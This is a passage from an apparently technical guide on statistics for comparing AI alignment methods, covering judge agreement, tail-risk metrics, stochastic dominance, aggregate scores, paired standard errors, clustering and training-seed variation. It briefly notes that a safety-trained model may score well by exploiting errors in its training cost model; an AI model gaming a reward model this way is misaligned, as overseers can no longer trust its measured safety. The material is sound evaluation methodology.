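KTO did slightly better than PPO on the kind of prompts used in training and far worse on both unfamiliar datasets. Comparing the methods on the same dataset is more reliable than comparing one method's scores across datasets, because the reference answers also differ between datasets. DataAdvisor's reference answers are especially detailed, so a method's win-or-tie rate may fall there partly because those answers are harder to match or beat.

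### How far to trust the five scores

To check the judge, three people made 1,920 judgments. They agreed with it on 98.4% of verdicts about false acceptance, 84.8% about proactivity, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. But the answers they judged came from four models outside the study's comparison, one of which was the judge model, so the judge may be less accurate on the models that the study compares. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every answer deserves the same verdict.

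GPT-4o agreed with the Llama judge on about 99% of verdicts about needless refusals, but GPT-4o mini agreed on only about half. Their agreement with the Llama judge on conciseness ranged from 38% to 65%. Random judge error probably doesn't explain DPO's low conciseness score, because such error tends to shrink differences, but the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

The choice of base model matters even more. On Qwen2, DPO complied with 42.4% of the harmful BeaverTails requests and KTO with 16.9%, which reverses their order on LLaMA. Janiak and colleagues did not test PPO on Qwen2. Their confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The SFT model was trained without safety data and the other four models with it, so the large safety gains over SFT partly reflect the data. The study is good evidence that similar averages can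 hide different behaviour, but it gives little support for calling any of the four methods the safest in general.

### Why a mean barely registers rare failures

Dividing results by dimension still leaves an average within each one. Suppose a judge gives 8 to ordinary answers and 1 to dangerous ones. Method A gives dangerous answers to 1% of prompts and method B to 0.1%. Their expected average scores are

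A: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.93

B: 0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × 1 = 7.99

Cutting dangerous answers from ten to one in 1,000 raises the average grade by only 0.06 points. If the overall standard deviation of the grades is 1.5 points, the difference in averages on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the improvement. Slightly better formatting could raise the average just as much. Win rate is no more sensitive, since fixing nine answers in 1,000 can raise it by at most 0.9 percentage points.

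Counting failures works better. The difference between ten dangerous answers and one is significant (p ≈ 0.01), even with the same 1,000 prompts. The team should set the threshold for a failure before seeing the results.

One answer per prompt may not be enough to find rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability q each time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k independent attempts is

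1 − (1 − q)^k

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses this formula in arguing that tests based only on a model's most likely answer underestimate risk. Suppose q is 1% with one method and 5% with another. The most likely answer could be safe with both, but the chance of at least one failure in eight attempts is about 8% with the first and 34% with the second. Simple sampling requires many answers when q is low, about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens 1% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs.

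### Worst groups and low quantiles

A worst-group score is a method's result on the group of prompts where it does worst. If the three safety datasets are the groups, the worst false acceptance rates on LLaMA are 11.0% for DPO, 17.9% for PPO, 34.3% for KTO and 45.8% for ORPO. This score is useful when a method has to be safe for every kind of request, because good results on a large group can't make up for bad ones on a small group.

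The worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of ten groups, and the team tests 50 prompts per group, the highest observed failure rate will average about 17%. Comparing two methods' worst-group scores is fairer if both methods are tested on the same groups, with the same number of prompts per group.

Other metrics look at the lowest grades without dividing prompts into groups. The example of ten prompts from the introduction to win rates is useful here. Model A won 70% of the comparisons, although two of its answers were terrible. In order, the grades were:

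A: 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9

B: 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8

| Metric | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | share of grades below a threshold, here 5 | 20% | 0% |
| Low quantile | highest grade among the lowest 20% | 3 | 6 |
| Tail mean | mean of the lowest 20% of grades | 2.5 | 6 |

The tail mean, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), reflects how bad the worst answers are, which a quantile can miss. If A's lowest grade fell from 2 to 1, its quantile would stay at 3, but its tail mean would fall to 2.

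### Stochastic dominance

Each of these metrics depends on a chosen threshold or percentage. Stochastic dominance avoids that choice by comparing the whole distributions.

B has first-order dominance over A if B's grade is at least as high as A's at every position in the two ordered lists. B is then at least as good on the mean, every quantile and the failure rate at any threshold. In the example, neither model dominates, because B's grade is higher in the two lowest positions and A's is higher in the sixth and tenth.

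Second-order dominance requires only that the mean of B's worst grades is at least as high as the mean of A's, whether one takes the worst 10%, 20% or any other share. B meets this requirement. Anyone who values higher grades, and values a point gained at the low end more than a point gained at the top, should therefore prefer B, despite A's 70% win rate. Dominance can disagree with a win rate partly because it doesn't depend on which prompt produced which grade.

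Exact dominance is rare in real data, so Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, measure how far a pair of models is from it. For first-order dominance of B over A,

violation ratio = (sum of squared gaps where B is below A) / (sum of all squared gaps)

In the example, A leads by 1 point in two positions, and B leads by 4 and 3 points in two others. The ratio of A's squared leads to all squared leads is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 16 + 9) = 7%, so B comes close to first-order dominance.

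Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics for each answer and compared language models on 5,000 examples. Comparing quantiles alone gave no clear ranking, but comparing tail means did. Flan-T5 ranked near last by both kinds of dominance and by ChatGPT's scores, but sixth by mean win rate, which doesn't account for how badly a model fails. The study mostly compared unrelated models rather than versions of the same model aligned by different methods.

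Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Safe RLHF uses a cost model that scores harmful answers higher, and trains a language model to keep the average cost low. Their alternative, RAD, pushes the whole distribution of costs below the starting model's. One version concentrates on the highest costs.

On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail. It gave safe answers to 97% of prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF would therefore look safer if judged by average cost, even though it gave unsafe answers more often. Two of the seven versions of RAD showed no improvement over Safe RLHF on the part of the distribution they were meant to improve.

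These safety results come from the cost model used in training, so the models may have learned to score well by exploiting its mistakes. With GPT-4o mini as an independent judge on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the tail version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%. This 3.7-point gap is little evidence of a difference, because the standard deviation between training runs was around 7 points. A version that gave gradually more weight to higher costs did better, with 30.4% wins, 20.7% losses and less variation between runs. The tail version also tended to be less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model.

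### Turning several scores back into one

A team that has to choose one method may still need an overall score. The simplest is a weighted sum:

overall score = sum of (weight × score on each dimension)

The weights should reflect what matters for the intended use. Equal weights don't give every dimension equal influence. In Janiak and colleagues' results, diversity ranges over only 6 points and proactivity over 53, so proactivity affects the order far more. Leaving out a dimension is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and this is enough to reverse the order of PPO and DPO:

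| Rule | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five dimensions | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Mean without conciseness | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Mean without proactivity | 63.7 | 58.9 |
| Harmonic mean of all five | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| Mean win rate against the other methods | 62.5% | 60% |
| Dimensions won when compared directly | 2 | 3 |

The harmonic mean gives more influence to low scores. For two scores a and b, it is

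2 × a × b / (a + b)

A harmonic mean makes it harder for a high score to make up for a serious weakness. Scores of 100 and 70 have an ordinary mean of 85 but a harmonic mean of 82.4. The harmonic mean still hides a gain on harmful prompts that comes with a loss on harmless ones, or the reverse, because scores of 80 and 90 give 84.7 whichever type of prompt has the higher score. It can also give the most influence to an unreliable score. For example, DPO's low harmonic mean comes mainly from conciseness, the dimension on which people and the judge agreed least.

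*Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) presents Mis-Align Bench, whose Alignment Score is the harmonic mean of coverage (the share of misaligned outputs that automated checks catch) and the share of aligned outputs that the checks correctly leave alone. On prompts about safety, a safety-tuned model had 97.6% coverage, but the checks wrongly flagged 56.1% of aligned outputs and left only 43.9% alone. The ordinary mean of 97.6 and 43.9 is 70.8, while the harmonic mean is 60.6. The version without safety tuning had 84.8% coverage, with 15.8% of aligned outputs wrongly flagged, so both means are 84.5. Its lead over the safety-tuned version is 14 points with the ordinary mean and 24 with the harmonic mean.

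The paper gives scores of 63.4 and 85.3, which its definition doesn't exactly reproduce, though the order is the same. The name "Alignment Score" is a larger problem because both parts of the score, as defined, measure how accurately the checks classify outputs. Two models could have the same score even if one gave misaligned answers ten times as often.

Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each dimension or task, averaged across those dimensions or tasks. Because it uses only ranks, it avoids adding together metrics with different scales, but it doesn't reflect the size of each gap and it depends on which other models are included. PPO leads DPO by 62.5% to 60% when SFT is in the comparison. Without SFT, the two tie at 60%, even though their own scores haven't changed.

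Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, used the theory of voting to study how easily large gains on a few tasks can put a model first. In their analysis, tasks are voters and models are candidates. They assumed that a developer could train a model to a perfect score on any chosen tasks without affecting the rest, then calculated the smallest number of tasks that would take each model to the top. These are the median shares of tasks:

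| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Pairwise majority requires a model to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. A mean is easier to manipulate because a large gain on a few weak tasks can outweigh small losses everywhere else. Mean win rate limits how much any one task can contribute, since a model can do no better than first on that task.

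For models already near the top, the protection is smaller. Training on five or fewer subjects was enough to put three models (14%) first on MMLU by mean and one (5%) by mean win rate. Both benchmarks test capabilities. The analysis also measures the effect of training on tasks rather than adding or dropping them, so it doesn't quantify how much the choice of tasks alone can change a ranking, although the PPO and DPO example shows that one dimension can be enough to change it.

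Other considerations matter besides resistance to manipulation. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM, a large benchmark suite, began with mean win rate but used mean scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025, because win rates depended on the set of models and were sensitive to small changes in scores. When comparing two alignment methods, it is usually clearer to report the separate scores and explain the weights behind any overall choice.

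### The cost of testing more groups

Dividing 1,000 prompts into ten groups of 100 raises the standard error of a 50% win rate from 1.6 points to 5, so a lead within a group has to be about three times as large to be significant. In the opening example, each group of 500 prompts was large enough to establish a 10-point change. With 20 groups of 50, the same change would typically be only 1.4 standard errors in each group.

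More tests also create more chances for a false positive. If two methods are equally good in every group, the probability that at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level finds a significant difference is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

With five tests, it is 23%. Tests on related dimensions aren't independent, which usually lowers these figures without removing the problem.

Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests are related. The team orders m p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant. Here are invented results for five dimensions:

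| Dimension | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | yes |
| Proactivity | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| Safety | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | no, stop here |
| Factuality | 0.030 | | no |
| Diversity | 0.40 | | no |

Four of the five would count as significant without the correction, but only conciseness would under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.05/5 for every test.

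A team can recover some of the lost power by naming its main dimensions in advance. If it had declared before the evaluation that its claim was about safety and factuality, Holm's thresholds for those two tests would have been 0.025 and 0.05, and both results would have been significant. Choosing the two after seeing the p-values would invalidate the correction. The team can still report the other dimensions, but it should present any surprising results there as findings to retest on new prompts.

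The plan also needs to cover losses. With 100 prompts in a group and success rates around 80%, an observed difference of zero has a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either way, so finding "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a serious one. A team that wants to claim its method improves safety without making answers less accurate should decide beforehand how large a loss in accuracy it would accept, then test enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

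## Calculating whether a difference exceeds the noise

Suppose a team tests models A and B on the same 500 prompts, and every answer either passes or fails. A pass could be a safe answer or, in an evaluation with an anchor, a win over it. The results are:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 210 | 90 |
| A fails | 60 | 140 |

A passes 300 prompts (60%) and B passes 270 (54%), so A leads by 6 points. With only the two pass rates, the team would combine their standard errors:

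unpaired standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.54 × 0.46/500) = 3.1 points

The lead divided by its standard error is called z. Here z is 6/3.1 = 1.9, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### The paired difference

The unpaired calculation treats the models as if they had answered different prompts. In fact, many prompts are easy or hard for both models, and the 350 on which both pass or both fail don't favour either one. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by taking a difference for each prompt. Let d be 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. With graded answers, d is A's grade minus B's. Then, for n prompts,

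gap D = (sum of d) / n

s² = (sum of (d − D)²) / (n − 1)

paired standard error = s/√n

In the example, D is (90 − 60)/500 = 0.06 and s² is about 0.296. The standard error is √(0.296/500), or about 2.4 percentage points, so z is about 2.5 and the lead is significant. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 10.8 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired standard errors whenever two models have answered the same questions, because they reduce noise without extra data. The reduction is larger when the models' results are more similar. For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test does nearly the same calculation using only the two disagreement counts, which are the number of questions that only the first model passed and the number that only the second passed. With counts of 90 and 60, the test statistic is (90 − 60)/√(90 + 60) = 2.45.

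A direct comparison between A and B is paired because the judge sees both answers to each prompt. If the judge preferred A on 90 prompts and B on 60, with 350 ties, A's win rate would be 53%, counting each tie as half a win. The standard error would be 1.2 points, giving a z of 2.5. The usual formula for a win rate's standard error doesn't allow for ties, so it would give 2.2 points and the result would no longer look significant.

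### The smallest gap the test could detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the test would find with 80% probability:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n

In the example, it is 2.80 × 2.43 = 6.8 points. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap is 2.80 standard errors, the estimate misses that threshold only when bad luck lowers it by more than 0.84 standard errors, which happens 20% of the time. Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to detect a gap of δ:

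n = (2.80 × s/δ)²

With s² at 0.296, a paired analysis needs about 650 prompts to detect a 6-point gap and four times as many, about 2,600, to detect a 3-point gap. An unpaired analysis would need about 1,070 prompts to detect the 6-point gap.

A's 6-point lead is therefore significant but smaller than the minimum detectable effect. Both can be true because significance requires an observed gap of only 4.8 points. If the true gap were exactly 6 points, about 69% of repeats with 500 new prompts would give a significant result.

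When power is low, a significant gap also tends to overstate the true difference. If A's true lead were 4 points, only about 38% of repeats would be significant, and those would show an average lead of about 6.5 points. A team that publishes only its significant results will tend to exaggerate its improvements.

Before the evaluation, the team has to estimate s from a pilot or from earlier results on similar models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a large number of model pairs on benchmarks with correct answers and found that, on many of them, the paired standard error of the gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Using the ordinary standard error as a shortcut in the example gives √(0.60 × 0.40/500) = 2.2 points, compared with the true 2.4.

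### How often leaderboard gaps fall short

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies the sample-size formula to two capability leaderboards. It divides the number of questions in each benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power, and calls the gap unresolved if this ratio is below 1. For A and B, the ratio is 500/650, or 0.77.

One leaderboard gave 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 11 were unresolved:

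| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

On the other, four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten were unresolved, despite a benchmark of 12,032 questions.

A resolved gap needs a z of at least 2.80, which is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.005. Statistical significance requires only 1.96, so an unresolved gap can still be significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.049, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed for 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The sample-size formula is more useful before an evaluation, when the team can enter the smallest gap it cares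 about.

Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut that gives about half the required sample size. The shortcut takes the number from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' results. For two models with true pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the paired formula gives 1,028 prompts. If the calculator gives 736, the shortcut gives 736 × 0.70 = 515. This is too few because the shortcut counts the variance of only one model, whereas the difference contains the variance of both.

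Kotawala attributes the figure 736 to two widely used programs, G*Power and R's pwr package. That figure is right for comparing one model with a fixed rate, but 736 prompts per model would give an unpaired comparison only about 50% power, so a team should check which calculation its software has done. An unpaired calculator that accounts for both models gives 1,471 prompts each, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses an unpaired-style approximation for power but offers a simulation that can include the correlation.

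### Prompts that come in groups

These formulas all treat prompts as independent. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 questions, each in five wordings. If A does better than B on one wording, it will probably do better on the others too, so the results contain less information than 500 separate questions would.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

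clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (d − D) within the group)²)

If all five wordings always gave the same difference, this would equal the standard error for 100 prompts, 5.4 points, and z would fall from 2.5 to 1.1. For groups of equal size m, a quicker calculation multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × c)

where c is the correlation between differences in the same group. With c at 0.2, the standard error rises to 3.3 points and z falls to 1.8, so even a moderate correlation is enough to make A's lead no longer significant.

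Miller measured the effect of clustering on the standard errors of single models' scores. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

Alignment evaluations have groups too. In MT-Bench, the two grades for each question form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six versions of each question about traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and calculates the noise by resampling whole questions with all their versions.

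Whether to group questions in other ways depends on the claim. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in one benchmark as groups, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rose from four to six out of nine. For one pair, 6.6 points apart, the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621 because the stronger model's lead came mainly from particular subjects. This correction makes sense for a claim that the lead would hold on new subjects, but it is too strict for a claim about those 14 subjects alone.

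### Noise from prompts and noise from answers

A different set of 500 prompts would give a different gap, and so would new answers to the same prompts. Wang calls the first kind of variation data noise and the second prediction noise. If each model answers every prompt K times and the team averages the results,

s² = ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models across prompts, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of each model's result when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Averaging more answers per prompt reduces only the contribution from σ²_A and σ²_B.

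Suppose ω² in the example is 0.10 and the two answer variances add up to 0.20, for a total close to the 0.296 above. With four answers to each prompt, s² falls to 0.15 and the minimum detectable effect falls from 6.8 points to 4.8. With unlimited answers, the minimum detectable effect would still be 4.0 points.

For the same total number of answers, using new prompts is better than repeating old ones because it reduces both kinds of noise. One answer to each of 2,000 prompts would lower the minimum detectable effect to 3.4 points. Repeated answers are most useful when the list of prompts is fixed, as on a standard benchmark.

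Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

These are the smallest observed gaps that would be statistically significant. A true gap must be about 1.4 times as large for the tests to detect it 80% of the time, which means 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

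Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different kinds of noise. The same problems tend to be hard for similar models, so pairing removes most of the data noise, and averaging then reduces the prediction noise. In a comparison of two training variants on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the paired z was 1.7 with one answer per task. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints of each variant. This is close to what the formula predicts, since Wang puts the data noise in this comparison at about a sixth of the prediction noise. However, the averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than the final model.

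Running the same prompts again does not measure data noise, so a gap that lasts throughout a training curve can still come from a lucky set of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests coding agents on 89 tasks. The benchmark's published intervals count only variation between reruns, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for every pair.

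Messing's results seem to conflict with Wang's on whether repeated answers are worthwhile. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Messing found that repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls for new questions and then for new prompt wordings. But Messing was estimating each model's accuracy, where most of the noise comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Much of that noise cancels in a paired comparison.

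The figures from Miller, Wang and Kotawala come from capability benchmarks, and nobody has shown that the same proportions hold for open-ended answers scored by an LLM judge. Two models aligned from the same starting point probably share even more of their strengths and weaknesses, which would leave mostly prediction noise. But a method that lengthens answers could help on some prompts and hurt on others, which would add data noise.

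A pilot with several answers per prompt can show whether a difference exceeds the noise. Measuring the variance of results on each prompt and averaging these variances gives a more stable estimate of the noise than comparing a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-prompt estimate.

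Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most likely next word, isn't a good substitute for averaging. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, it will always be right at temperature zero, and if it answers correctly 40% of the time, it will always be wrong. The result for each question no longer varies, but results differ more between questions.

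### The judge and its instructions

The calculations so far also hold the judge model and its instructions fixed. Messing estimated how much scores depend on those choices, using three judges' ratings of 141 responses from four models on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular responses or under particular instructions contributed another 29%. The wording of the instructions had almost no effect on its own.

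In Messing's data on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that account for these choices, so the corrected standard errors are about two to three times as large.

Adding more prompts doesn't solve this problem. On Chatbot Arena data, Messing checked how often the 95% interval from one judge and one set of instructions contained the average over three judges and five sets. With 100 comparisons, the intervals were reasonably reliable. With 2,000, they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a single judge's ratings.

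These figures probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two methods. If the same judge rates both and is equally strict with each, its strictness doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Disagreement between judges about which model is better still matters, but Messing's analysis doesn't separate it from other kinds of disagreement.

Kaplan's evidence is closer to an alignment comparison because he used the same judge on each model before and after fine-tuning. He found that most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have, though it would not remove a judge's bias.

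The team can check whether the result depends on the judge by calculating the paired gap separately for each of several judges. If A leads by 6, 2 and 7 points with three of them, the average lead is 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points from the variation between judges alone. Three judges are too few for a precise estimate, so reporting all three gaps is better.

### One trained model is not the method

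Method A's 6-point lead is a difference between two trained models, one from each method. Training again with a different random seed changes the order of the data and other random choices, so it produces a different model. A claim that method A is better than method B has to allow for this variation.

Let t be the standard deviation of the true scores of models trained with the same method. If both methods have the same t, and the team trains each one r times, training variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of

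√(t²/r + t²/r)

With t at 2 points and three runs of each method, this part of the standard error is √(4/3 + 4/3) = 1.6 points. Noise from prompts and answers adds to it, so adding prompts can't bring the total below 1.6 points.

With one training run per method, the standard error from training is 2.8 points. Combining this with the 2.4-point standard error from the paired comparison gives √(2.8² + 2.4²) = 3.7 points, so the 6-point lead has a z of 1.6. The same data can therefore be good evidence that one model is better than the other but weak evidence that its method is better.

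Three runs per method also give only a rough estimate of t. If the team estimates it from those six runs, a standard t-test requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The measured gap would have to be at least 4.5 points to reach significance, and the true gap would have to be about 6 points for the test to have 80% power.

Changing the decoding seed, which controls the random choice of words in an answer, can't replace retraining the model with a new training seed. A training seed changes the model itself and can make it better or worse on many prompts at once, while decoding seeds affect each prompt separately, so their effects average out over many prompts.

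Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a question-answering benchmark, paired tests found significant differences between the models more often than chance would explain, although on HellaSwag they did so less often. The extra significant results on NQ reflected real differences between the models, but they were not evidence of a difference between training methods, because the models were all trained with the same method.

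Measurements of training variation in preference training range widely. The study of 20 DPO variants reported ±2.27 points for plain DPO over five runs, while the standard deviation in the safety comparison by Chittepu and colleagues was around 7 points. The largest figures come from the Gemma-2B runs of Oh and colleagues. These are the changes in benchmark accuracy, with standard deviations:

| Reward model in training | Random selection of pairs | Active selection of pairs |
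|---|---|---|
| Beaver, trained for safety | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa, a weaker one | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The standard deviations measure variation in capability, so they don't show how much a win rate would vary. Accuracy under random selection varied so much because it collapsed in some runs. An average with a standard error describes such results poorly, since it can suggest a moderate loss that hardly any run had. Reporting every run, or the number that collapsed, is clearer.

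The team also has to decide which runs to report before seeing their results. Messing calculates the expected advantage of picking the best of several equally good attempts by multiplying the standard deviation by the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. For five runs, this maximum is 1.16, so if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best run would be expected to score about 2.3 points above the method's average. Comparing it with a single run of DPO would overstate the new method's advantage by about 2.3 points on average.

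### Dividing a fixed budget

Messing uses a pilot to estimate each source of variance, then predicts how precise other designs would be. A similar formula can include training runs. For the gap between two methods,

variance = 2t²/r + P/p + W/w + J/j

Here each method has r training runs, w answers and j judgments, and p is the number of different prompts. P, W and J are the variances from prompts, answers and repeated judgments. The formula leaves out smaller effects, such as a training run that happens to do well on particular prompts.

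Suppose t is 2 points, or 0.02, and P, W and J are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The team could use its budget in these ways:

| Runs per method | Prompts | Answers per method | Judgments per method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.2 points |
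| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2.2 points |

Judging the same answers three times barely reduces the noise. Using the same number of judgments on new answers to the same prompts reduces it more, and using them on new prompts reduces it further. Using three training runs reduces it the most. In the last row, each run of method A is matched with one run of method B, and each pair answers a different set of 500 prompts, so every comparison is still paired.

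The best division between runs and prompts depends on how much training runs vary. If this variation, t, were only 0.5 points, one run on 1,500 prompts would have a standard error of 1.6 points, while three runs on the same 500 prompts would have a standard error of 1.9. Adding prompts would then reduce the error more than adding runs, and it would cost less.

Training also costs far more than judging an answer. If every run gets new prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per run is

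√((P + W + J)/(2t²) × cost of a training run/cost of an answer and its judgment)

When t is 2 points, this number is about 600 prompts if a training run costs as much as 1,000 judged answers, and about 1,900 if it costs as much as 10,000. Once the team has that many prompts, it should save for another training run instead of adding more.

The team can use three judges for about the cost of one by dividing the prompts among them, as long as the judges are similarly priced and the same judge sees both methods' answers to a given prompt. In Messing's safety data, using three judges and three sets of instructions on every response cut the standard error of the safety rate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five sets of instructions and eight repeats of every judgment cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only about another 5%.

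A pilot can supply the numbers for the formula. Three or more baseline runs give a rough first estimate of t. Sampling several answers to each of 100 prompts, and judging some of those answers more than once, can separate the other three variances. If the pilot shows that the budget is too small to detect the smallest improvement worth having, the team can narrow its claim to the particular models it trained or wait until it can afford more runs.

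## Testing the metric before relying on it

A correct standard error doesn't make a metric useful. If a judge chooses between answers by coin flip, a 5% test on its win rates will have the correct false positive rate, 5%, but it can't detect a real improvement. If a judge always picks the longer answer, the same test will find many differences, but all of them will be differences in length. To distinguish such judges from a good one, a team can run the whole evaluation on comparisons for which the team already knows the right result.

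| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two sets of answers | about 5% of comparisons are significant at the 5% level | clearly more than 5% are |
| Known differences | larger differences give more detections, in the right direction | detections don't increase, or point the wrong way |
| Same content, different length, format or tone | the result stays within a range set in advance | the result moves by as much as the gaps the team wants to measure |
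| Human judgments on new prompts | metric and people agree on which of two similar methods is better | they agree only when the methods are far apart |
| Equivalence of two methods | the 90% interval lies inside a range set in advance | the interval extends beyond it, so the question stays open |

### A model compared with itself

One model answers every prompt twice, and the team analyses the two sets as if they came from methods A and B. The true difference is zero, so any consistent gap comes from the evaluation. For example, if the judge favours the answer it reads first and A's answer always comes first, A will win more often than B.

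Estimating the false-positive rate takes many such comparisons. In 100 independent comparisons, a sound test at the 5% level gives about five significant results, and chance can easily produce anywhere from one to nine. The probability of twelve or more is less than 1%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on capability benchmarks in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They reran an 8B Llama model with the same setup, then with different software and hardware, which should not change its quality. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its 25,282 results switched between right and wrong, but their tests detected no significant decline in any of the four cases.

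The procedure around the model can also create a measured difference. To check for this, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unchanged model through the code he used for a modified one, with a setting that provably leaves the distribution of answers the same. The check exposed two bugs during development. A team testing an alignment method can serve the baseline model exactly as it serves the new one. In a later study of drift, Kaplan found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as many claimed improvements.

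The same-model test can't detect an analysis that wrongly treats related prompts as independent, because the true difference is zero on every prompt. In the drift study, accounting for the grouping of paraphrased questions roughly tripled the variance of some comparisons between different models. If two models were equal on average but differed that much from question to question, a test at the 5% significance level that ignored the grouping would report a difference about 26% of the time.

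The test also leaves out variation between training runs. To include it, a team can train one method several times and compare the runs. With the earlier figures of 2 points for training variation and 2.4 for the paired standard error, a test that accounts only for the standard error would find a significant difference between two runs of the same method about 20% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a related problem in a comparison of two ways to compress a model. Changing only the random sample of text used to set up the compression reversed the order of the two methods in five of eight comparisons.

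### Known differences

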